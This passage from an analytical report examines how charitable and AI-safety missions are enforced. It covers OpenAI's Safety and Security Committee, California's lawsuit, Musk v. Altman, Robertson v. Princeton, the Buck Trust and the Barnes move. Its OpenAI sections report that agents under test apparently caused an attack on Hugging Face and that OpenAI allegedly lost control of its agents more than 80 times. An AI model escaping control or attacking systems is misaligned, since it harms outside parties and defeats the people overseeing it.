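OpenAI had earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told its Safety and Security Committee. It has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

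The SSC's most specific power is to halt a release, and the models in this incident were still in testing. Its authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have intervened. But if its part-time directors mainly review models shortly before launch, they may have no regular occasion to examine tests that begin months earlier.

OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. In November it also announced that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. These assessors may learn things that the SSC doesn't have the time or staff to discover. But the memorandum does not require their presence, so it gives the states no grounds to object if later leaders send them away.

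### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement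 on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule on confidential information while trying to warn an outside evaluator, and the public evidence does not show whether OpenAI would have treated a similar breach on another subject as harshly. Either way, the effect on other employees could weaken the SSC. Its members depend on people inside the company to tell them what is going wrong, much as the 2023 directors depended on Sutskever and Murati. The memorandum gives the chair access to board papers but does not protect employees who bring the committee bad news.

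### What a stock market listing would change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to go public, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Nothing in the memorandum ends the Foundation's powers when the company goes public. The Foundation keeps them as long as it holds its Class N shares, and the company needs the Foundation's consent to issue most new shares that carry a vote in electing directors.

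Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, and a listing would still change how easily they could do so against the Foundation's wishes. If all shares count equally and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, holders of about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. If new shares reduced the Foundation's stake to 20 percent, holders of about 83 percent would be enough. But small shareholders often do not vote, so a listing could also make such a majority harder to assemble.

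The greater risk probably comes before the listing. Investors might pay more for a company whose directors they could choose, and bankers might advise the Foundation to weaken its rights. The Foundation's board would then decide whether to agree, and nine of its 11 members are also directors of the company raising the money. California would have at least 21 days to respond to a proposal that materially reduced the Class N rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its annual report that these rights, and the SSC's contract, will survive a listing.

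### California's suit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that the community shares. It does not use the memorandum as its legal basis.

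Bonta's central accusation nevertheless resembles a claim that OpenAI broke its promise to consider only the mission. He wrote in his newsletter that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). To enforce the promise, he would have to show what OpenAI's directors considered when they made particular decisions, but under consumer law he can focus on what OpenAI told the public and how it ran its tests. He can also seek remedies that the memorandum does not provide. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), these include penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant and any profits from the alleged violations.

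Consumer law applies to companies whether or not they made a founding commitment, so a victory for Bonta could make OpenAI safer without establishing that its promises about the Foundation and the SSC are enforceable. According to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026), 42 state attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI in June over user safety, data practices and child protection. Only two states had negotiated the restructuring agreements. Bonta's suit also makes the Foundation, which is supposed to guard the mission, a defendant beside the company it oversees, and any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of charitable money.

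The dispute also casts doubt on how well the state can monitor OpenAI. In the memorandum, OpenAI promised to give Bonta's office "timely information" about its operations for their regular meetings. In the complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation and answering his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

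OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The judge will have to assess those claims without first deciding what the memorandum requires, and Bonta can still bring a separate case under it.

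## Donors in court: Robertson v. Princeton and Musk v. Altman

California's attorney general can sue to enforce OpenAI's charitable mission because that is part of his job, but donors often have no right to sue. Relatives of a donor to Princeton University sued in 2002, and Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. Both suits got further than the traditional rule against donor suits would suggest, but neither led to a ruling on whether the recipient had betrayed the gift's purpose.

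### Who may enforce a gift's purpose

Under the traditional rule, only the attorney general, not the donor, can sue to enforce the terms of a completed gift to a charity. Donors can protect themselves by reserving rights in the gift document, such as the right to take the money back or send it elsewhere if the charity breaks the terms.

Connecticut's Supreme Court applied this rule in 1997 against the Carl J. Herzog Foundation, which had given the University of Bridgeport $250,000 for scholarships in medical-related education. The money went to nursing students until the university closed its nursing school in 1991. The foundation alleged that the university had then spent the gift on general purposes, and asked the court to order the fund restored or moved to another charity. The case ended without a court deciding whether the allegation was true.

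The foundation had relied on a state law that let a university drop a restriction on a gift if the donor agreed in writing. A lower appeals court thought it "anomalous" to require donors' consent and then bar them from suing when a university acted without it. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Carl J. Herzog Foundation, Inc. v. University of Bridgeport* (FindLaw). It reasoned that the law's drafters wanted to help charities escape outdated restrictions, and that suits by donors would have defeated this aim. The drafters were also concerned that donors who keep control over a gift can lose their tax deduction, so the official commentary states that a donor "has no right to enforce the restriction".

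The traditional rule protects charities from lawsuits by donors and their heirs. But the rule works only if an attorney general notices a problem and thinks it worth pursuing, which is unlikely for a $250,000 scholarship fund.

Some courts and legislatures have since loosened the rule. In *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001), a New York appeals court let a donor's widow sue on behalf of his estate alongside the attorney general, partly because donors are better placed to watch over their own gifts. The donor, R. Brinkley Smithers, had pledged $10 million in 1971 for an alcoholism treatment center, and after his death the hospital planned to sell the center's building. The attorney general had already settled with the hospital on terms that the widow considered too weak.

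The Uniform Trust Code, a model law from 2000 that most states have adopted, lets anyone who creates a charitable trust sue to enforce it. It does not give this right to people who simply donate to a charitable corporation. A donor may therefore have to prove that a gift created a trust, and Musk's case against OpenAI depended on whether his gifts had created one.

### The Robertson gift to Princeton

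In 1961 Marie Robertson, an heiress to the A&P supermarket fortune, gave $35 million to support graduate education at Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School. The money went into the new Robertson Foundation, which existed only to fund the graduate program. The foundation's certificate of incorporation described the school as a place to prepare for "careers in government service", with particular emphasis on international affairs.

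Princeton appointed four of the foundation's seven board members and the family appointed three. According to Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008), federal tax law required this, because a foundation that exists to support one charity must be controlled by that charity, not by the donor's family. The family could attend every meeting and question every expense, but it could not outvote Princeton's appointees.

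This arrangement caused little open conflict during the roughly 20 years that Marie's husband, Charles, chaired the board. Princeton's president took over as chair shortly before Charles died in 1981. By the time of the lawsuit, both sides had inherited the promise from people who could no longer explain it. *Robertson lawsuit settled*, Ollwerther's article in the university's alumni magazine, reports that Shirley Tilghman, Princeton's president during the lawsuit, thought such a foundation worked well while the donor was still there to "sit at the table" and explain the gift. In her view, the trouble began when the Robertsons' son William started to reinterpret what his father had wanted. William thought that Princeton had failed to honor its commitment for decades.

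The board held its first contested vote in 2002, over whether to hire professional managers for the endowment. The foundation later chose Princeton's own investment company, over the strong opposition of William Robertson, who had served on the volunteer committee that managed the money until then. He, his sisters and a cousin sued that July. They also complained that Princeton had spent $22 million on two buildings without the board's authorization and was not serious about preparing students for the federal government. They wanted to move the whole foundation to another institution.

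Princeton replied that it had followed the gift's terms and that the school was a leader among its peers in placing graduates in first jobs "in the government and nonprofit sectors". The certificate mentions careers in government but not in nonprofits, so Princeton's claim shows how a purpose can widen without an obvious breach. A graduate who joins an aid organization is serving the public, but a judge would have had to decide whether that was close enough to what the Robertsons had paid for.

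The case lasted 76 months without reaching trial. According to Princeton, the family tried to examine almost every spending decision over 47 years. The university handed over nearly half a million pages, and lawyers took more than 80 depositions. Each side spent about $40 million or more, and Princeton's lawyers expected a trial and appeals to cost each side at least another $20 million. The family paid through the Banbury Fund, a charitable foundation it controlled, whose assets fell from about $50 million to less than $20 million.

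They settled in December 2008, six weeks before the trial was due to start. The main terms were:

- The Robertson Foundation would close, and its assets would move to a fund that Princeton alone controlled. These had been worth more than $900 million in June, and both sides assumed at least $700 million after that autumn's financial crisis.
- A new foundation set up by the family would receive $50 million plus interest between 2012 and 2018 to prepare students for government service.
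- The Banbury Fund would get back $40 million in legal costs.
- Princeton would recover the legal costs that its insurer had not paid, which Ollwerther put at about $25 million.

All of these payments came out of the Robertson Foundation, so about $65 million that Marie Robertson's gift had earned for educating public servants went to lawyers instead. That is nearly twice the original gift, without adjusting for inflation.

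Both sides said they were satisfied with the settlement. William Robertson called the terms "more than a slap on the wrist", while Princeton's general counsel said they amounted to less than a seventh of anything the family had previously offered to accept. Princeton did better on control. According to Princeton University's *Settlement retains Princeton's control, use of Robertson funds* (2008), the new fund has the same purpose as the foundation "as understood and interpreted by Princeton". The family also lost the three seats it had used to oversee the money. But it secured $50 million for the purpose it thought Princeton had neglected, and other universities could see how much a dispute with a donor's family might cost.

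### What Musk said his money had bought

Musk's gifts to OpenAI included quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017. They also included $12.7 million for office rent, which he finished paying in September 2020. He left the board in February 2018 after a struggle over who would control a possible for-profit company. His federal suit, filed in August 2024, originally made 26 claims. The central claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached it by turning OpenAI into a closed, commercial business.

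A gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research, but not if the charity may use it for its general purposes. Musk said he donated to OpenAI on the conditions that it remain a nonprofit and that its technology be open source, meaning free for others to use and build on.

Musk's evidence was mostly messages. When Altman asked him in 2015 for $30 million over five years, Musk replied that governance was "critical" and he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later Altman described a plan for a "pure play" nonprofit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until his cofounders made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

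Brockman's private notes from that November helped Musk's case more than anything his cofounders had said to him. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose). He added that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The notes are good evidence that Brockman doubted the assurances were honest, but weaker evidence of a trust, because Musk had made many of his donations before he received those assurances.

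OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk's donations came without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce" (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI denied promising to remain a nonprofit forever. Its lawyers argued that Musk had supported a for-profit arm himself and objected only when he could not control it. He had also suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow".

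The two sides also disagreed about whether the charity had been harmed. OpenAI pointed out that its nonprofit held a stake in the business worth roughly $200 billion, which made it one of the richest nonprofits in the world. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). A charity can grow richer while losing control of its work, so the value of the stake does not refute Molo's complaint, though it makes it harder to argue that someone stole the charity's money.

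### Whether Musk could sue

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Musk sue as a donor but not on the nonprofit's behalf. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring because whether a charitable trust existed was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She still found that Musk had standing, and explained why more fully in January 2026, when OpenAI asked her to end the case without a trial.

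Her reasoning, in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, traces how California gradually loosened its rule. In 1964 the state's Supreme Court let trustees sue over a charity's purpose because attorneys general could not realistically police every charity alone. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue the foundation of the University of California, Los Angeles, over a professorship the donor had funded and the university had not properly filled. The American Law Institute's summary of trust law, which many judges follow, stated in 1959 that people who create charitable trusts could not sue to enforce them, but its 2012 edition states that they can.

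OpenAI also objected that its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation and that Delaware does not let donors sue. Gonzalez Rogers applied California law anyway, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets, run its operations and allegedly broken its duties in California. A charity that incorporates in a state with few rights for donors may therefore gain little protection from donor lawsuits if it does its work elsewhere.

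OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any legal interest by donating through intermediaries. Much of his money passed through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity that give the donor an immediate tax deduction. The sponsor owns the money, and the donor can only recommend where it goes. The judge found that Musk could still sue because he had recommended OpenAI and the sponsors had followed his advice. The opposite ruling would have prevented donors from suing over a large share of modern giving.

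Musk won on essentially the same question that ended the Herzog Foundation's case. These rulings came from one trial judge, though, and another court could disagree.

### The problem of finding a remedy

Musk's victory on standing left open what remedy he could seek. In January 2026 he asked that the nonprofit pay him personally its allegedly wrongful gains, which he put at more than $100 billion. If he had won on those terms, he would have taken that money from the charity he accused others of stealing.

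On April 7, less than three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his request. He asked that any money awarded go to the nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove Altman and Brockman as officers, undo the 2025 restructuring, and supervise OpenAI's future product releases and fundraising.

OpenAI (2026) objected in a court filing that Musk was now suing on the nonprofit's behalf, although the judge had ruled in May 2025 that he could not. It added that California law lets only a director, enough of a nonprofit's members or the attorney general ask a court to remove a director. It also said Musk's plan would displace the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had spent more than a year reviewing the restructuring.

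OpenAI had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the difficulty for donors is real. Winning their money back harms the charity, and the law mostly reserves the power to seek reforms for directors and the state. The Herzog Foundation's request to move its gift to another charity falls somewhere between the two. It might be the most practical remedy for a donor whose money the charity still has, but OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years earlier.

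### The verdict of May 2026

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and lasted three weeks. On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had waited too long to bring his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different conclusion, but she accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding".

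The jury answered only the questions about timing. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached one, or whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The verdict interrupted a separate hearing on remedies, an hour into testimony from Musk's expert, who attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

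Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it "substantive" because, in his view, Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled on an appeal by early December 2026. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), and appeals courts usually defer to trial courts on such questions. Winning the appeal would probably give Musk another chance to prove his case, not a finding that OpenAI had betrayed anyone.

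Musk could also pursue a second phase of the lawsuit, on competition law. Swift (2026) reports that the evidence from the first trial will not help him, because the judge concluded from it that the industry has "a lot of competition".

Even if the court had fully decided the charitable trust claim, it might have said little about safety. Musk's alleged conditions concerned OpenAI's nonprofit form and open technology, and Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about the dangers of AI. If she had enforced those conditions, OpenAI might have had to publish powerful models that its own safety staff wanted to keep closed. A donor who cares most about safety has to state that priority in the terms of the gift.

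### What separated the two suits

The Robertsons had better documents than Musk did. Their foundation's certificate of incorporation stated its purpose, and the foundation existed only to serve that purpose, while Musk had to show that a series of messages had created a trust. The certificate still did not prevent a six-year lawsuit, because the two sides disagreed about what it required Princeton to do.

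The family's seats on the board probably mattered more. All three of its appointees were among the people suing, and trustees have a much safer claim to standing than a donor's descendants. The Herzog opinion cites a 1971 New Jersey decision that heirs generally cannot enforce a charitable trust, and the Robertsons were suing in New Jersey. Their seats also let them see the accounts regularly. Musk had co-chaired OpenAI's board, but when he resigned he lost his vote, his access to board papers and the right to ask a court to remove another director. If he had still been a director in 2019, even an outvoted one, his legal position would have been stronger than it was when he sued as a former director in 2024.

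An ordinary donor could not have afforded either suit. The Robertsons had a $50 million foundation to draw on, and Musk is the richest person in the world. People willing to spend that much also tend to want something for themselves. Musk had founded a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023, and the judge remarked on the irony of his complaining about OpenAI's for-profit structure while building a for-profit company "in the exact space". William Robertson was defending his family's say over a large endowment. A donor with such motives may still have a valid claim, but the motives are a reason not to rely mainly on donors to protect a mission.

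The Robertsons got money for their parents' cause. Musk got nothing from the court, but his suit made OpenAI's leaders answer questions under oath. Much of the public evidence about Altman's dismissal in 2023 comes from this case, as do Brockman's notes. The Herzog Foundation's suit ended before the foundation could learn what the University of Bridgeport had done with its money.

### Why drift runs into time limits

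Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment, counted from when he discovered the alleged wrong or should have discovered it. Because he sued in August 2024, he had to show that he had no good reason to know of the breach before August 2021. OpenAI's history of changes made this difficult.

| Date | What happened at OpenAI | What Musk knew or did |
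|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Altman drafted terms for a for-profit arm | Received the draft and did not reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announced the for-profit arm, with a cap on investors' profits | Asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment | Could have read the public announcement |
| September 2020 | Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to the GPT-3 model | Wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" and made his last payment |
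| August 2021 | | Last date before which he could not have known of the breach, for the three-year limit |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion | Said that this deal revealed the full extent of the breach |

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had not told him the most important facts. Investors' profits were capped, but investors could take more than $250 billion before any excess went to the nonprofit. OpenAI had also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about either. In January 2026 she found the argument strong enough to go to a jury, which rejected it in May.

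The jury's conclusion was reasonable on this evidence, because someone who writes that a charity is "captured" by a large company has already noticed a problem. Time limits on lawsuits are also useful, because memories fade and other people make plans around the existing arrangement. By 2024, thousands of employees and investors had relied on a structure that OpenAI announced in 2019.

But a mission is hard to enforce when it changes gradually, because a longer record of decline is stronger evidence both that the mission has changed and that whoever is suing should have noticed earlier. Suppose a donor gives money on the condition that safety research stays a priority, and the safety team's share of computing power then falls from a fifth to a fortieth over six years, as in the earlier example of drift. If the donor sues after three years, when the share is a tenth, the developer can argue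 that safety research is still a priority and that the cut is temporary. If the donor waits until the sixth year, the developer can argue that the decline was obvious three years earlier.

A donor on good terms with a charity's leaders will usually prefer reassurance to a lawsuit, which makes delay more likely. Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled", and his cofounders then told him they were committed to the nonprofit. The judge accepted that such reassurances might excuse a delay, but a donor who relies on them risks suing too late.

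Whether the gift still exists also matters. OpenAI's lawyers argued that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations well before the three-year period began, so it could not have misused them by changing direction later. The Robertson endowment, given in 1961, kept growing and paid for the graduate program every year, so the family could still dispute its use in 2002. A founder who wants a gift to bind distant successors would do better to provide an endowment than to cover the first few years' expenses.

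Attorneys general have more time to sue. California's Government Code gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets, and officials who meet a charity's leaders regularly may spot a change sooner than a donor who has left. Founders can also make drift from the mission easier to challenge by replacing a general aim with duties that have deadlines, such as spending a fixed share of the budget on safety each year. Each missed deadline is then a separate breach, so an enforcer who overlooked the first can still sue over the next.

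## Changing a charity's purpose in court: the Buck Trust and the Barnes Foundation

Successors who want to escape a founder's terms can ask a court to change them, instead of drifting from them and hoping that nobody sues in time. American courts can do this under two doctrines, cy-près and deviation. Two famous requests had opposite outcomes. In 1986 a California judge refused to let the Buck Trust's trustee spend the gift outside one wealthy county. In 2004 a Pennsylvania judge let the Barnes Foundation's trustees move an art collection that the founder had told them to leave in place.

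### The two tests

Deviation is easier to obtain than cy-près, so it matters whether a court considers a term part of a gift's purpose or only a means of achieving it. Suppose a donor leaves money for a free clinic and names the building it must occupy. Treating the sick is the purpose and the building is probably a means, but if the donor grew up on that street, a judge might decide that the location is part of the purpose. In *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*, Lopez (2009) writes that courts have struggled to apply this "hazy distinction" consistently.

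Under the traditional version of cy-près, whoever wanted to change a trust's purpose had to prove that the trust was charitable, that the donor had a general wish to help charity beyond the one cause named in the document, and that the original purpose was unlawful, impossible or impracticable. The court then chose a new purpose as near as possible to the old one.

Section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code relaxed this test. In Montana's version, it applies when a purpose "becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve, or wasteful" (Montana Code Annotated's *Cy pres* (2023)). Courts now presume that the settlor (the person who created the trust) had a general wish to help charity, unless an opponent disproves it. The new use must be "consistent with the settlor's charitable purposes", but it no longer has to be the nearest one available.

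A law against racial discrimination can make a scholarship's terms unlawful, and the end of a disease can make the purpose of a fund for fighting it impossible. Gary, in *Restricted Charitable Gifts*, suggests that an endowment's purpose may become wasteful if the endowment grows until it earns far more than its program needs. "Impracticable" is harder to define. Tait (2018) quotes the Iowa Supreme Court's observation that many believe "no precise definition of the standard exists".

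Under Section 412, which covers deviation, a court may change a trust's terms because of circumstances the founder did not anticipate, if the change "will further the purposes of the trust". The court should follow the founder's probable intention as far as it can. It may also change purely administrative terms, even without unanticipated circumstances, if keeping them would be impracticable or wasteful or would hinder the running of the trust. According to the drafters' comments, which the Kansas Judicial Council reprinted, the aim is "to modify inopportune details" so that the trust better serves the founder's broader purposes.

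Many charities hold restricted gifts without a formal trust. For these gifts, section 6 of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act sets much the same tests. Nearly every state has adopted this 2006 model law. The charity must notify the attorney general, who can take part in the case, but it need not tell the donor. A charity can change a small, old fund without going to court if it gives the attorney general 60 days' notice. The drafters suggested a limit of $25,000 and a minimum age of 20 years, and Colorado raised the limit to $100,000, adjusted for inflation.

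The drafters' commentary to the Colorado Code's *Release or Modification of Restrictions on Management, Investment, or Purpose* (2022) gives an example that resembles the Herzog Foundation's dispute with the University of Bridgeport. A university that closes its nursing school might turn a small nursing scholarship fund into other scholarships, but it could not use the money to build a football stadium.

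Lopez thinks section 413 gives too much weight to the public interest and too little to donors' wishes, and wants courts to presume that donors cared only about the cause they named. Kansas's drafting committee also preferred its state's older test. The judges in the Buck and Barnes cases applied earlier versions of the doctrines, not either model law.

### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck, the widow of a doctor who had invested in oil, died in 1975 in Marin County, north of San Francisco. She left most of her estate for "providing care for the needy in Marin County, California" and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. Her main asset was stock in Belridge Oil, a small company whose shares seldom traded. According to *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987), the tax authorities accepted a value of about $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought the stock for $253 million, and by early 1987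 the trust held about $450 million. Marin was then the second-wealthiest county in the United States.

Buck had chosen the San Francisco Foundation, which made grants in five Bay Area counties, to distribute the money. According to its own account, *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*, the foundation was soon giving Marin far more than its other four counties combined, and community groups elsewhere put it under "tremendous pressure" to share the money.

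The foundation, like most community foundations, had given itself a "variance power" to change the purpose of a gift without going to court, but using it required a unanimous vote of its distribution committee. In January 1984 four members voted to spend some of the money outside Marin, two voted against and one abstained. The foundation treated the majority vote as permission to file a cy-près petition and filed one four days later. John Elliott Cook, the lawyer who had drafted Buck's will, said he had never known about the variance power and would not have recommended the foundation if he had.

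### The argument that the money could do more good elsewhere

The foundation argued that a dollar would do more good in poorer counties nearby, so spending everything in Marin had become "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient". It did not claim that Marin had run out of needs. John Simon, a Yale law professor whom the foundation consulted, added that donors usually match the reach of a gift to its size. He wrote that Buck had no idea how large her gift would become, and that she might have shared the money with Marin's neighbors if she had known.

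Judge Homer Thompson rejected both arguments. He held that neither inefficiency nor ineffective philanthropy made a purpose impracticable. He also found that Buck had wanted the money to stay in Marin "irrespective of its value". All five wills she signed between 1961 and 1973 contained the Marin restriction. According to Cook, she believed the stock was worth much more than its market price.

The foundation's own records hurt its case. In January 1983 its director, Martin Paley, wrote that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the trust's income and would for at least five years. That May, a consultant reported that no level of giving was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs. The foundation had also known about the sale to Shell when it agreed to distribute the money.

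The petition also forced the foundation's staff to testify that grants they had made in Marin were inefficient, to show that grants would achieve more elsewhere. Marin's charities called the resulting list of grants a "hit list", and groups that had been reluctant to attack the foundation began pressing the court to remove it. Paley told Dale that he had asked beforehand whether the case would require such testimony, and that the lawyers had assured him it would not. The foundation's lawyer took "strong exception" to this account but said client confidentiality prevented him from explaining.

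Early in the trial, Thompson excluded evidence about needs in other counties. Dale disagrees with the many journalists who thought this ruined a promising case. The foundation's lawyers had already been warned in a 1979 memo that no US court had applied cy-près as liberally as the foundation would need. Its best hope was to persuade a higher court to change the law, and Thompson's ruling on the evidence gave it something to appeal. But in July 1986, after nearly six months of trial, the foundation dropped its petition and asked to resign as trustee. Other supporters of the change refused to settle, so Thompson still had to decide the question. He ruled against them on August 15, and nobody appealed.

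Because of its attempt, the foundation lost its largest fund and laid off much of its staff, and its director resigned. In return, its opponents agreed not to seek damages from it. The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees, including about $3.9 million for the foundation's lawyers. The new Marin Community Foundation took over in 1987, supervised by a court-appointed special master. The trust is now worth over $1 billion and has paid out another $1 billion in Marin, according to the Marin Community Foundation's *Our History*.

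Thompson's reading of "impracticable" was strict, but the alternative would have put nearly every restricted gift at risk. Money could almost always do more good somewhere else, so if that were enough, trustees could have a donor's restriction lifted whenever they found a better use for the gift. Opponents of the petition also warned that breaking Buck's will would discourage other donors. That claim is weaker, since Dale knew of no data on it and pointed out that Britain had greatly expanded cy-près in 1960 without anyone measuring whether donations fell.

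Anger at the result helped persuade reformers to add "wasteful" to the modern test, but that change might not have saved the petition. The American Law Institute, whose summary of trust law uses the same word, warns that a "better use" for the money is not enough. The foundation would have had to show that Marin could not use the income sensibly, and its own consultant had suggested that Marin could. The will was also less restrictive than its critics acknowledged, because it limited where the foundation spent the money but not who could benefit. A research institute in Marin, for example, could help people anywhere.

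### The Barnes Foundation

Albert Barnes, a physician and collector, kept one of the world's great collections of modern painting at a gallery and school in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. His indenture, the document that set the terms of his gift, barred his trustees from selling or lending any of the art. It also required the paintings to stay "in exactly the places they are" after he and his wife died.

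Barnes also planned for his succession. Months before his death in 1951, he replaced the University of Pennsylvania and the Pennsylvania Academy of the Fine Arts in the indenture with Lincoln University, a small, historically Black college, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lincoln U to control 1 Billion Barnes art collection*. Lincoln would eventually nominate four of the five trustees.

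Despite the detailed terms, the foundation asked judges to change parts of the indenture at least 20 times after Barnes died, according to WHYY's *Barnes move leaves tangled legal legacy, lingering hard feelings*. By 2002 it said it had used up its endowment. It could not sell paintings to raise money, and local zoning rules severely limited the number of visitors.

That year the trustees asked Judge Stanley Ott, of the county court that oversees charitable trusts, to let them enlarge the board from five members to 15 and move the gallery to central Philadelphia. Three charities, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Lenfest Foundation and the Annenberg Foundation, had offered to help raise $150 million for a new building and an endowment if the gallery moved.

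### How Lincoln lost its majority

Lincoln had a reason to fight this, because its four nominees would be a small minority on a board of 15, and Ott ruled that it had standing to do so. In 2003 the dispute nearly ended the plan. The Barnes Foundation's chairman, Bernard Watson, said that donors had already pledged $100 million and that the money would be lost if the trustees withdrew their petition. He warned that the foundation would then probably declare bankruptcy, which could lead to a takeover by the state's attorney general, Mike Fisher (Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Bid to Move Famed Art Collection Might Be Called Off*).

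Lincoln accepted the loss of its majority after the governor arranged a compromise. How freely it agreed is disputed. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donors Held Hostage* describes Lincoln's board as "state-run", and opponents of the move later alleged in court that Fisher and other officials had put improper pressure on the university. They relied on what Fisher said in *The Art of the Steal*, a 2009 documentary about the move. Ott never held a trial on the allegation.

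Fisher's office supported the trustees' petition, although its job was to protect the charity's purpose. Broad Street Review, a Philadelphia arts magazine, reported that Ott complained in January 2004 that the office's lawyers had "merely sat as second chair" to the foundation's lawyers. He called this an "abdication" of the office's responsibility. A few of the foundation's students opposed the move, but Ott allowed them only a limited role.

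Ott let the trustees enlarge the board, but he wanted evidence for their claims before deciding on the move. As he applied it, the doctrine of deviation permitted only the least drastic change that would rescue the foundation, so he told the trustees to find out how much they could raise by selling a farmhouse called Ker-Feal and art that was not on display, and to study whether a Philadelphia gallery would cover its costs. Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood* quotes him as saying that museums' ethical objections to selling art might have to yield to "the donor's expressed wishes".

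On December 13, 2004, Ott approved the move. He had concluded that such sales were unlikely to save the foundation and that it needed a more accessible site to avoid going broke, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004). He considered the requirement to stay in Merion "not sacrosanct" because it was a means of providing the art education that Barnes wanted. That day, the three charities welcomed the chance to introduce "thousands of people" to Barnes's ideas (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2004).

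Critics thought the trustees had been too eager to leave. A commentator for ArtsJournal (2008) argued that they could have raised enough money to stay in Merion, and found it inexplicable that they had not immediately used their permission to enlarge the board and bring in new donors. The criticism is hard to test, since nobody seriously tried to raise the money. But the charities' offer helped create the necessity that the trustees described to Ott. The foundation could get $150 million in Philadelphia but not in Merion partly because the donors had made the move a condition.

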